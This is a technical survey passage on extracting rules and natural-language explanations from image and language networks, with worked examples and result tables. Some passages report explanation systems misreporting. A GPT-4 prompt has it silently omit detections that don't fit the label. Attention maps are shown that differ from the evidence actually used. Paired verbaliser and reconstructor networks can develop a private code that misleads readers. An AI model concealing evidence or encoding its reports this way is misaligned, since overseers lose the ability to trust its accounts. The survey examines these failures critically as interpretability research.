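If binarising the kernels loses too much information, one remedy is to train the network so that binarising loses less. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi do this in *Elite BackProp* by giving each class a small group of "elite" kernels. During training, the program keeps a running total of each kernel's activation for each class. The $K$ kernels with the highest totals for a class become its elite, and the program penalises any other kernel that is active for that class.

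For a kernel outside the elite, the penalty is its activation multiplied by its running total, divided by the total of the weakest elite kernel. Suppose that $K$ is 2 and that the totals for "bedroom" are 100 for bed, 80 for pillow, 40 for wall and 8 for sink. Bed and pillow incur no penalty. The multiplier is 40/80 = 0.5 for wall and 8/80 = 0.1 for sink, so a wall activation of 3 adds 1.5 to the total penalty. Training multiplies this total by a small constant and tries to reduce it together with the usual classification error. The penalty is heaviest for kernels that only just missed the elite. (The paper calls the multiplier the probability that the kernel is inactive, which seems to be the wrong way round for these kernels.)

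Kasioumis and colleagues then grew decision trees from the binarised kernels, and compared the results with those from ordinary training:

| | Three road scenes: ordinary | Three road scenes: elite | Six animals: ordinary | Six animals: elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Fidelity of the rules | 82.4% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Kernels used | 44 | 12 | 54 | 26 |
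| Rules | 56 | 36 | 63 | 32 |

A simpler technique, which keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, also improves fidelity. On the animal task, it reached a fidelity of 71.2%, and its network was more accurate (91.9%) than the one produced by elite training. But its rules used 48 kernels, so the main advantage of elite training on that task is a smaller vocabulary.

It also shortens NeSyFOLD's rules. For the ten kinds of room, Padalkar and colleagues cut the number of conditions from 131 to 65 and raised fidelity from 46% to 49%. For the traffic signs, fidelity rose from 75% to 85% on average, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was 13 points.

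Padalkar and colleagues use the size of a rule set to measure how easy it is to interpret, citing experiments in which people had more difficulty with larger sets. But a rule set can also be too small to be informative. After elite training, six kernels and seven conditions were enough to separate desert roads, forest roads and streets with a fidelity of 92%. That is about two kernels for each kind of road, so the argument for any one output is very short. If a kernel responds to nearly everything in forest scenes, calling it "tree" makes the rule seem to explain the classification when it mostly repeats the label.

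Elite training also means the method is no longer post-hoc, because Kasioumis and colleagues retrained every layer. Their rules describe the new network, so they can't explain a decision the original network already made.

In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of accuracy to binarising the kernels after training. They instead make the kernels sparse and class-specific during training, and report 9% better accuracy and 53% smaller rule sets than earlier methods.

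### Vision transformers

All these systems rely on kernels, which vision transformers don't have in the same form. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's list with information from all the others. An extra list, not tied to any patch, gathers information from the whole photograph, and the network usually computes the label from it. No part of this extra list obviously corresponds to a place or an object.

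Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the final classifying layer with what they call a sparse concept layer. Each of its units produces a number between 0 and 1. They train the network to meet three requirements: photographs of the same class should give similar patterns, few units should be active at once, and each activation should be close to either 0 or 1. They enforce the last requirement with the entropy penalty

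$$H(z) = -z \ln z - (1-z)\ln(1-z),$$

which is 0.69 for an activation of 0.5 but only 0.20 for one of 0.95. When the program later rounds the activations to 0 or 1, it should therefore lose little. FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the rounded values, and NeSyFOLD's procedure supplies the names.

Padalkar and Gupta report that the rules classified photographs more accurately than an ordinary vision transformer, by 5.14% in their abstract and by an average of 5.5% in their introduction. Turning a network into rules normally reduces accuracy. But they also trained the transformer differently, and requiring it to represent photographs of the same class similarly may account for some of the gain.

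The rules here are part of the classifier, so they describe its last step exactly. They don't explain how the transformer arrives at the true-or-false values. Training encourages each unit to be active mainly for one class, so the units may become class detectors. A unit that is active for every bedroom would probably be named "bed", and the rule "bedroom if bed" would then be circular, though the name would hide this.

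### Learning "above" and "left of"

None of the rules so far can describe how the parts of an image are arranged. A face with its nose above its eyes has the same parts as an ordinary face, so a rule that only lists parts can't tell the two apart. For *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) made collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in the usual places or mixed up, and trained three networks to tell the two kinds apart. All three were more than 99% accurate.

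To find the parts, they trained probes for eyes, nose and mouth that scan a layer of the network position by position. The probes' outlines were rough, with overlap scores just over 0.22 in the worst cases, but the program needs only a centre point for each part. It uses the middle of the largest connected area that a probe marked. For the eyes, it uses the middle of each of the two largest areas.

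Next, the program computes relations from these points. Part A is above part B if it is higher and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way with the directions swapped. An eye 20 pixels to the left of the nose and 30 pixels higher is both above the nose and left of it, but an eye 20 pixels to the left and 70 pixels higher is only above it.

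The facts about each picture now have the form "this face contains part 12", "part 12 is a nose" and "part 12 is above part 14". Learning rules from such facts is the task of inductive logic programming, which can generalise over relations between things as well as over their properties. Rabold and colleagues used a program called Aleph:

1. Pick a picture that the network classified as a face.
2. Write the most specific rule that fits it, using all the available facts.
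3. Drop conditions from the rule to find a more general version that covers many faces and few non-faces.
4. Remove the faces that the new rule covers, and repeat until none are left.

They gave Aleph 100 pictures, 50 from each of the network's two classes. They chose the pictures for which the network's confidence was closest to the boundary between the classes, because the rule should match the network's answer where that answer is most likely to change.

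For VGG-16, Aleph found that a picture is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The third part has no name in the rule, but it has to be an eye, since only the eyes are left. On 1,998 test pictures, this rule gave the same answer as the network in 99.60% of cases. The figures for the other two networks were 99.05% and 99.75%. (The 100 pictures used for learning came from the same 1,998, which could have raised the figures only slightly.)

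These are the highest fidelities of any system in this section, but much of this is due to the task. If mixing up a face means putting the same four features in the same four places in a different order, there are only eleven wrong arrangements, because the two eyes are interchangeable. The VGG-16 rule excludes all eleven. The network is also almost always right, so any correct description of a face would almost always agree with it. "The nose is in the middle and the mouth is at the bottom" would agree just as often, although it contains no relations between parts. The high fidelity therefore doesn't show that the network compares the positions of the nose and the mouth. Moving all the features up together would help test whether it does, because this would change where the parts are but not how they are arranged relative to each other.

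The program also calculates the relations, such as "above", itself. The probes show that the network contains information about where the nose is, but the program works out "above" from the coordinates, using a definition that Rabold and colleagues chose. This definition can make the words misleading. The rule for AlexNet requires some part to be left of the nose, above the nose and above the mouth. In ordinary English, this would also be true of a face with the nose and mouth swapped. The rule probably excludes such faces because an eye is then too far above the nose to count as "left of" it.

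Labelling is the most laborious part. Rabold and colleagues used 500 pictures with outlined parts for each concept, including those for testing. A later version explains one picture at a time and needs much less labelling. It collects 20 similar pictures and uses Grad-CAM to find the most important patches in each, and a person names the patches in only four of the pictures. A program then extends the names to similar patches in the other pictures before Aleph searches for a rule. The person can choose words that suit the problem, but the rule covers only this small group of pictures.

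### Reasoning with an ontology

The remaining system, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, takes its rules from an ontology instead of learning them. It uses the network only to find out which facts hold for a given picture. The pictures are simple drawings of trains whose wagons contain circles and other shapes. They trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train, with about 99% accuracy.

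The ontology defines types of train by their parts. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a freight wagon contains other shapes. A freight train has at least two freight wagons. A long train has at least three wagons of any kind, or at least two long wagons. A long freight train is both a long train and a freight train, and a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

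To connect the ontology to a network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite train a small "mapping network" for each concept. It takes about 10,000 activations from the original network's final layers and outputs whether the concept applies. It works like the probes described earlier, but it can have up to three layers, so it isn't limited to a single weighted sum.

Suppose, then, that the network has classified a picture as type B. The ontology alone shows only that the train must be a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks read the activations for the same picture and report that it is a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. A reasoning program adds these observations to the ontology and looks for the smallest sets of statements from which "type B" follows. Formally, a justification $J$ for the output $\varphi$ must satisfy

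$$J \models \varphi, \quad \text{and} \quad J' \not\models \varphi \ \text{ for every } J' \subset J.$$

The program finds one with four statements:

- This is a long train.
- This is a freight train.
- A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.

Without any one of these statements, the conclusion no longer follows. The argument leaves out the observation that this is not a passenger train, because the conclusion follows without it. A train that was both a passenger train and a long freight train would have more than one justification, and the program could give either.

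The argument stops at "this is a freight train" because a mapping network supplied that fact directly. With another mapping network for "has at least two freight wagons", the program could justify that fact too. How far the explanation goes therefore depends on which concepts people have chosen to map.

Each mapping network needed 800 labelled pictures for training and 200 for validation. With so few examples, mapping networks usually did better than new convolutional networks trained on the pictures, so the relevant information must be easier to extract from the activations than from the pixels. Sometimes a few activations were enough. For "war train", a type defined by a passenger car and a wagon with reinforced walls, a search procedure reduced the input from 10,480 activations to 4, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%.

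De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected the concepts relevant to a network's task to be the easiest to find in its activations, and they mostly were. No mapping network could find wagons with open roofs, which were irrelevant to all three types. But a mapping network could recognise long trains from the type C network's activations, because most type C trains in the data happened to be long. The definition of type C mentions long wagons, but not long trains. So finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it belongs in the argument for the label.

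They then looked for justifications for 1,000 pictures per network:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" here means that the mapping networks were right about the train in the picture. The classifier may not have used those facts, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how it might have reached its output.

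The results also benefit from an ontology whose definitions of types A, B and C match the ones that determined the labels in the data. Nobody can write such a definition of "bedroom" for classifying photographs. An ontology might state that bedrooms usually contain beds, but the reasoning program couldn't use that to prove that a photograph shows a bedroom.

### What the arguments can express, and what they cost

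| System | Absence | Arrangement of parts | Hierarchy of concepts | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | yes | no | no, though rules can link kernels across layers | a name for each kernel in the rules |
| NeSyFOLD | yes, with exceptions | no | no | outlined objects in some photographs, or names |
| Rabold and colleagues | possible, but not in the rules found | yes | no | concepts, outlined parts and definitions of the relations |
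| de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite | yes | no, but it can count parts | yes | an ontology and about 1,000 labelled pictures per concept |

These systems base "not" on different evidence. In ERIC and NeSyFOLD, "no sink" means that a kernel stayed below its threshold. A mapping network learns from examples with and without the concept, so its "no" is itself a prediction, although it can be wrong. The difference matters to the reasoning program because a fact missing from an ontology is unknown, not false. The program can't conclude that a train is not a passenger train unless a mapping network predicts it.

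The systems also differ in when people do their work. With ERIC, people name the kernels after the program has chosen them, which can mean examining 33 kernels instead of 512. Some of the chosen kernels may respond to things that have no good name. Townsend and colleagues found one that responded most strongly to photographs with only "something in the centre" in common, such as cars, a lake or planks of wood. They called it "TreesMisc", and it still appeared in the rules.

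Like Rabold and colleagues, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite choose their words before looking inside the network. This makes both groups' arguments easier to read, but a pattern like that one could never appear in them, even if the network depended on it. Both groups could add concepts, and Rabold and colleagues suggest starting with a much larger set and letting Aleph discard the irrelevant ones. But each extra concept would need its own labelled pictures, and somebody would still have to think of it first.

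## How does the argument become a sentence?

A rule or proof still has to be translated into English. A program can fill in a template, a network can learn from human-written explanations, or a large language model can put the evidence into words. Several methods from 2026 skip the argument and train a model to describe activations directly.

### Templates

In NeSyFOLD's notation, the bedroom rule is

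`target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(X), pillow(X), not sink(X).`

where `:-` means "if" and X stands for the photograph. A template pairs each part of the rule with a fixed phrase:

| Part of the rule | Phrase with a gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `target(X,'bedroom')` | This is a ___ because | This is a bedroom because |
| `bed(X), pillow(X)` | there is a ___ and a ___ | there is a bed and a pillow |
| `not sink(X)` | and no ___ | and no sink |

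The sentence has one phrase for each condition, and the same rule always produces the same sentence. Anyone who knows the template can turn the sentence back into the rule, so this step can't lose or add a condition. But errors from earlier steps remain. If the kernel labelled "bed" was responding to a sofa, the template still prints "bed". The fixed phrases also present facts about kernels as claims about a room, though Sawant and Krejčí's wording of the same rule is closer to the facts because it describes what "the model detects".

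Some rules make awkward sentences. Padalkar and colleagues give this example for bathrooms:

`target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

Here `ab1` is the learning program's name for an exception and has no English equivalent. A template can print "and exception 1 does not apply", which doesn't explain what the exception is, or it can spell out the exception's rule. For the bedroom with the washbasin, spelling it out gives "This is a bedroom because there is a bed, and there is not a sink without a pillow", which is correct but unnatural. Proofs from s(CASP) avoid some of this because they include only the steps that applied to one photograph.

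NeSyFOLD's numbered labels cause another problem. If a rule requires the kernel "cabinets1" to be active and "cabinets2" to be inactive, a template that drops the numbers would print "there are cabinets and no cabinets".

### Learning from human sentences

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write the sentence itself. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five human-written descriptions. The network receives 8,192 activations from a bird classifier, along with the species the classifier chose, and writes one word at a time.

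The first part of its training is the same as for an image captioner. For a photograph $I$ of species $C$, training reduces

$$L_R = -\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_0, \dots, w_t, I, C),$$

which makes each word of the human description more likely, given the words before it. (The paper omits the minus sign.) This produces accurate descriptions that may explain nothing. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits a western grebe, but Hendricks and colleagues point out that it could also describe a Laysan albatross. The grebe's red eye is what distinguishes the two.

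To encourage such details, they trained a second classifier to guess the species from a sentence alone. The generator's reward for a sentence $\tilde{w}$ is the probability that this classifier gives to the right species, so training minimises

$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. The sentence classifier was right for only 22% of new human descriptions, but guessing would be right for 0.5%.

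The reward applies to whole sentences because "black" and "red eye" each fit many species, while a black bird with a red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so the gradient of the reward can't pass back through it. Instead, the program samples a sentence, scores it and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. If "a black bird" has a reward of 0.05 and "a black bird with a red eye" has a reward of 0.6, the second gets twelve times the weight in training.

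Hendricks and colleagues compared the full generator with four reduced versions. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs:

| Version | Photograph | Species | Reward | Rank of the right species (1–200) | Bird watchers' average rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | yes | 13.1 | 2.78 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and species | yes | yes | no | 17.7 | 2.97 |
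| Description | yes | no | no | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photograph and reward | yes | no | yes | 19.8 | 3.22 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. The fifth column shows where the correct species ranks when each sentence is compared with human sentences about every species.

Ranks from 1 to 5 average 3, so the full generator leads only slightly with 2.78. The definition version came second, although it never receives the photograph and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. (Hendricks and colleagues say in their text that the description version came second, but their own figures contradict this.) A sentence can therefore satisfy an expert fairly well without containing any information about the photograph or about how the classifier chose the label.

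### Features the classifier never used

Nothing in this training depends on what raised the classifier's score. Suppose that the score for "western grebe" is

$$S = 2 \times \text{long neck} + 0 \times \text{red eye}.$$

The generator receives both activations, and people often mention the red eye when they describe this species, so it writes "This is a western grebe because it has a red eye". The bird has a red eye and a unit responded to it, but the classifier would have given the same label if the bird's eyes had been shut.

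The species label can also lead the generator to name features that aren't in the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues gave their generator a photograph of a cliff swallow mislabelled as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird. The resulting sentence described the swallow as having a red belly and a blue head.

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to remove such features with a "phrase-critic". The generator writes 100 candidate sentences. A program splits each one into phrases, such as "red beak", and a separate network finds the region of the photograph that best fits each phrase. The critic then scores the whole sentence. To train it, the researchers changed attributes in human sentences, for example from "red head" to "black head", and required the true sentence to score at least 1 point higher than the false one:

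$$\max(0,\ S_{\text{false}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1).$$

People checked the phrases for 2,000 photographs. With the critic, the share of sentences in which every phrase was right rose from 52.1% to 62.0% (the paper's text gives 51.5% and 59.7%), so more than a third still contained an error. In one case, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the sentence described the beak as red.

The critic compares the sentence with the photograph, so it can't detect the grebe error, where the sentence mentions a feature that is present but that the classifier didn't use. Hendricks and colleagues accept this and describe their sentences as rationalisations of a decision.

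### Pointing while writing

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a model that marks its evidence as well as describing it. The model first answers a question about a photograph or names the activity in it. It then computes an attention map, a 14 by 14 grid of positive weights $\alpha(p)$ that add up to 1, and averages the image features $f(p)$ with those weights:

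$$\bar{f} = \sum_p \alpha(p)\, f(p).$$

The part that writes the sentence receives this average, the answer and any question. A region with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the average. The map developed because writing good sentences requires the right features, and the researchers never trained it on outlined regions.

The sentences came from people who had seen the correct label but not the network's activations. They completed "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." three times for each of 18,030 photographs. When the model had answered correctly, judges rated 45% of its explanations for questions and 38% of its explanations for activities as at least as good as a person's. Without the attention map, the figures were 40% and 21%.

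The model also has an earlier attention map, which it uses to choose the answer. Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had outlined as evidence:

| Rank correlation with people's outlines | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Map used to answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Map used to explain | 0.34 | 0.39 |

They present this as a benefit of learning from explanations, and it is one if the aim is to find evidence that people accept. But it is a worrying result for faithfulness. For activities, the map behind the answer was almost unrelated to the human evidence, while the map shown with the sentence was moderately related to it. A user who sees only the second map could easily think the answer rested on better evidence than it did.

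*Attentive Explanations*, the 2016 version of this work, shows the problem more openly by printing both maps for comparison. In its skiing example, the model attended to the skis and legs when choosing "skiing" but to other evidence when justifying the answer. The paper concludes that a model need not attend to the same evidence in both steps.

### Wording the evidence with a language model

In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) start from the classifier's units instead of from human explanations. Their pipeline works on any standard convolutional classifier that is already trained:

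1. Run the photograph through the classifier and use layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten units with the highest relevance to the label.
2. Name each unit with MILAN, a program that collects the training images that activate the unit most and writes a short phrase for what they show.
3. Divide the unit's feature map into a 3 by 3 grid and keep the cells where the activation exceeds half its maximum. Fixed rules merge cells into longer regions, such as "entire bottom".
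4. List the label and the ten units, with their phrases and positions, and have GPT-4 turn the list into a short text.

The text for one photograph begins with the explanation that the model chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the image, followed by a mention of mountains in the upper half. These positions are approximate, because "upper half" covers the top two rows of a three-row grid and "lower half" covers the bottom two. Each covers two-thirds of the photograph, and they share the middle row.

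The ten units form a list of evidence rather than an argument. No rule in the chain links "water" to "lakeside", and GPT-4 supplies that connection. The list contains only units that supported the label, so the text can't include the absence of a sink as a reason.

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the pipeline on ResNet18, a small network that classified only 41.4% of its validation images correctly. They compared the pipeline's texts with those of an ordinary captioner and of NLX-GPT, a system trained to answer questions about images and explain the answers. Five experts and five non-experts rated the texts from 1 to 5. In the other tests, people read an explanation and then covered the parts of the photograph that it gave as reasons, covered everything else, or chose up to five units to switch off.

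| | Captioner | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Convincing (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Gives a sense of how the decision arose (1–5) | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 |
| Label changed when people covered the reasons | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Label changed when only the reasons were visible | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Label changed when people switched off chosen units | 20% | 19% | 66% |

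The ratings measure plausibility, and the pipeline did best on the two that concern explanation. Still, its scores were close to the middle of the scale. Non-experts gave it only 2.70 for being convincing, while experts gave it 3.44.

The last three rows come closer to measuring faithfulness because they test the network. Covering the named regions changed the label for 88% of photographs, so those regions usually mattered. However, people could cover up to half of each photograph, and Wojciechowski and colleagues report no comparison with randomly placed rectangles of the same size. Showing only the named regions also changed the label for 66% of photographs. Either the text had left out something the network needed, or the white rectangles affected the classification.

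The pipeline had its largest lead in the test that switched off units, but this test favours it. People chose the units from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the pipeline's texts contain those same phrases, while the other systems use no information about the units. The result is good evidence that the units mattered and that readers could recognise them in the text, but much weaker evidence that the text explains the decision as a whole better than the other systems' texts do.

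### What the language model adds and leaves out

Because the pipeline stores its evidence as a list, checking the last step is simple. Wojciechowski and colleagues showed people the list and the text, without the photograph, and asked whether the text contained anything that was not in the list. They repeated the test with Llama 3 70B, a language model that anyone can download:

| Share of texts | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
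|---|---|---|
| With invented content | 8% | 46% |
| With important omissions | 44% | 64% |
| Correct about merged positions | 82% | 82% |
| Acceptable overall | 58% | 58% |

Llama 3's texts contained invented content almost six times as often, yet people found just as many of them acceptable. So overall approval is a poor way to detect invented content, even when people can see the evidence.

This test counts only what the language model added to the list. If MILAN gives a unit the wrong phrase and GPT-4 repeats it, the text still passes. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an addition. In an explanation of "volcano", one unit's label described a gusher of water, and GPT-4 added that the water "could be interpreted as lava". The list had no unit for lava, but the added words make an odd piece of evidence seem to fit.

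The omissions are more serious, because GPT-4 is instructed to make some of them. Under its prompt, it must drop detections that don't fit the label and never mention having done so. The prompt's example is a unit for animal heads when the label is "dentist". But if such a unit is among the ten that most supported "dentist", that may be the most useful thing a reader could learn about the network. If a classifier recognised bedrooms mainly by a stain on the camera lens, the explanation would mention the pillows but not the stain.

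A template would have printed the animal heads. The result would look foolish, and people would probably rate it less convincing, but it would be more faithful. Changing the prompt would restore much of that faithfulness while keeping the text fluent, and a program could then check that every unit on the list appears in the text.

### Describing activations directly

Other methods drop the list as well. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) takes the activations of one layer at the last word of a text, which form a single long series of numbers. A small network called an adapter converts these numbers into a few artificial "words" for a language model, which writes out the information they contain. Training adjusts the adapter and a small set of extra weights, while the rest of the language model stays fixed. This method and the others described below are meant for networks that process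 text, so they provide no direct evidence about image classifiers.

Training such a decoder is difficult because nobody has a correct description of an activation to give it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way round this in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which use two copies of the network under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$:

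$$h \rightarrow z \rightarrow \hat{h}.$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with an English passage instead of a list of features.

This removes several weaknesses of the symbolic chain. It needs no fixed vocabulary or threshold and does not assign each unit one word, so a description can cover a concept that the network represents with a mixture of units. Readers also get a sentence without first examining the images that activate a feature.

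The drawback is that no phrase is tied to a particular piece of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the original method to three of Anthropic's Claude models. *From Correlation to Cause*, a 2026 paper on features in language models, reports that the resulting explanations were informative but made verifiably false claims about the input. The rate of false claims did not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with the standard training, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

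Without a list of extracted evidence, researchers need another way to detect invented claims. They can compare each claim with the text that the network was processing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter test. It generates stories and marketplace scenes by filling the gaps in a fixed template, so the researchers know exactly what each text contains and which gaps come before the point where they record the activation. Suppose they record the activation after "Anna went to Lisbon and bought a". If the explanation mentions a lamp, the verbaliser has made it up, even if the next word in the story is "lamp". A program can check this without a person or another language model.

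The same study found wording that was false but still helped the reconstructor. This can happen because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together and can develop a private code. If the verbaliser always writes "Paris" for stories set in Lisbon, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Paris" as Lisbon and rebuild the activation accurately. Correcting the word to "Lisbon" would then make the reconstruction worse. So a good reconstruction doesn't show that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. One safeguard is to score the text with a second reconstructor not trained with the verbaliser.

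*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticizes the reconstruction criterion itself. A text scores well on reconstruction if it identifies the activation, but it can do that without explaining the activation, just as a fingerprint can identify a person perfectly without showing anything about what the person did.

Chen's remedy, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single best guess. Suppose that one explanation fits activations of 4 and 6 equally often, while another fits 5 three-quarters of the time, and 3 or 7 one-eighth of the time each. The best single guess is 5 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training rewards both explanations equally, even though the first rules out 5 and the second makes it the most likely value. In tests on three families of language models, Flow-NLA kept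 the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims. They tested whether the explanations could reveal that a model had been misled by a hint or had silently fabricated something. All their measures improved early in training, but some of the auditing measures could get worse with further training.

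Replacing only one symbolic step involves a similar trade-off. People preferred GPT-4's concepts to those from Concept Induction, but Dalal, Rayan and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* that using GPT-4 makes the explainer a black box. Likewise, someone who doubts a verbaliser's sentence can only examine another neural network.

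## Can the symbolic layer tell when the network is wrong?

A network can give a wrong label or give the right label for a bad reason, such as labeling a bedroom correctly because of its curtains. These two failures need different checks.

The five-step chain ends by comparing the rules' answer with the network's, but this comparison is a poor way to detect wrong labels. Padalkar and colleagues' rules disagreed with their traffic-sign network on 25 of every 100 images. Since the network was 98% accurate, at least 23 of those disagreements would be false alarms. Detecting a network's mistakes requires a different kind of rule.

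### Rules about mistakes

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review a method called error detection and correction rules. Their example is a network that gives each photograph of a car both a make and a country. If it outputs "Toyota" and "US-made" for the same car, the two labels conflict, and a rule can withdraw the first:

- error in "Toyota" if the model says "Toyota" and also says "US-made"

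In general, a rule for one label lists several conditions, any of which is enough to flag that label. A condition can come from another output of the same network, from a second network, or from a fact about the input, such as a vehicle's speed. Like SCRuFFy, the welding system whose rules worked only on a network's outputs, the method doesn't need access to the network's weights or hidden activations. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) write in *Metacognitive AI* that such rules yield an explanation of the errors as a by-product. This explanation is limited, because "US-made" is a reason to doubt the label "Toyota" but doesn't show what went wrong inside the network.

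Suppose the model labels 100 photographs "Toyota" and 80 of them do show Toyotas. Its precision for this label, the share of its "Toyota" labels that are correct, is 80%. The rule flags 15 of the 100 labels, and 12 of those 15 are wrong. Withdrawing the flagged labels leaves 85, of which 77 are correct, so precision rises to 90.6%. But this also removes 3 correct labels. If the collection contains 100 Toyotas, the model's recall (the share of Toyotas that it labels correctly) falls from 80% to 77%.

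To see when flagging helps, let $P$ be the precision, $s$ the share of labels that the rule flags and $q$ the share of flagged labels that are wrong. The rule removes a share $s$ of all the labels, and $s(1-q)$ of them were correct. The new precision is

$$P' = \frac{P - s(1-q)}{1-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P' - P = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\big[q - (1-P)\big].$$

In the example, this is $(0.15/0.85) \times (0.8 - 0.2)$, or 10.6 percentage points. The first factor is always positive, so flagging raises precision exactly when $q > 1 - P$, that is, when flagged labels are wrong more often than the model's labels overall. Shakarian and colleagues prove this without assuming that the condition and the errors are independent.

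The requirement is easy to meet. If only 4 of the 15 flagged labels were wrong, precision would still rise slightly, to 69/85 or 81.2%, even though the rule would have discarded 11 correct labels. A gain in precision is therefore hard to interpret without the loss of recall, which is $s(1-q)R/P$ for a model with recall $R$.

### Choosing the conditions

People supply a list of candidate conditions, and a program works out which ones signal errors. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much a rule may reduce recall. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the Toyota rule may withdraw the label from at most 3 of the 100 real Toyotas. The program keeps adding the condition that catches the most errors within this limit, and stops when no remaining condition stays within it.

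This is fast but can miss the best combination. Suppose condition A catches 12 errors and 3 correct labels. Condition B catches 8 errors, condition C catches 7 different ones, and each also catches one correct label. The program picks A first, which uses up the whole allowance. B and C together would have caught 15 errors and only 2 correct labels.

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, choose conditions by a different measure, the F1 score for errors:

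$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{errors flagged}}{\text{labels flagged} + \text{all errors}}.$$

The Toyota rule's score is 24/(15 + 20), or 0.69. A rule scores high only if most of the cases it flags are errors and it catches most of the errors, so a rule that flags only a few obvious cases scores low.

A correction rule replaces the model's label with another, for example by relabelling a car as a Dodge if the model outputs "Toyota" and "US-made". Finding the right replacement is harder than finding the error. Suppose that the 12 wrongly labelled cars belong to six other makes, including Dodge, with two cars of each. Relabelling all 15 flagged cars as Dodges would fix 2 labels and make the 3 correct labels wrong. "Toyota" is still the best single guess, even though the flag is correct 80% of the time. Shakarian and colleagues also show that relabelling can raise the precision of "Dodge" only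 if the share of actual Dodges is higher among the relabelled cars than among the cars the model already labels as Dodges.

### How well the rules do

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, or travelling by bus, car or train. The conditions in these rules used a speed limit taken from the training data and a separate yes-or-no network for each kind of travel.

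| Network | Flags that were errors | Errors that were flagged | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN with attention | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The detection figures are surprisingly good. If both halves of the table describe the same tracks, discarding the flagged labels of the CNN (the plain convolutional network) would leave a set that is about 99.4% correct. But correction did not improve the same network's results, which is hard to reconcile with such good detection. A separate "walk" network reliable enough to expose wrong "bus" labels should often supply the right label too. The detection figures need to be independently replicated before anyone relies on them.

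A second test left walking and driving out of the training data. With rules learned from the remaining three classes, accuracy on all five rose by 6.4% to 8.5%, although the rules could not output either of the missing labels. After the rule learner received 20% of the samples from the missing classes, accuracy reached 65%, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

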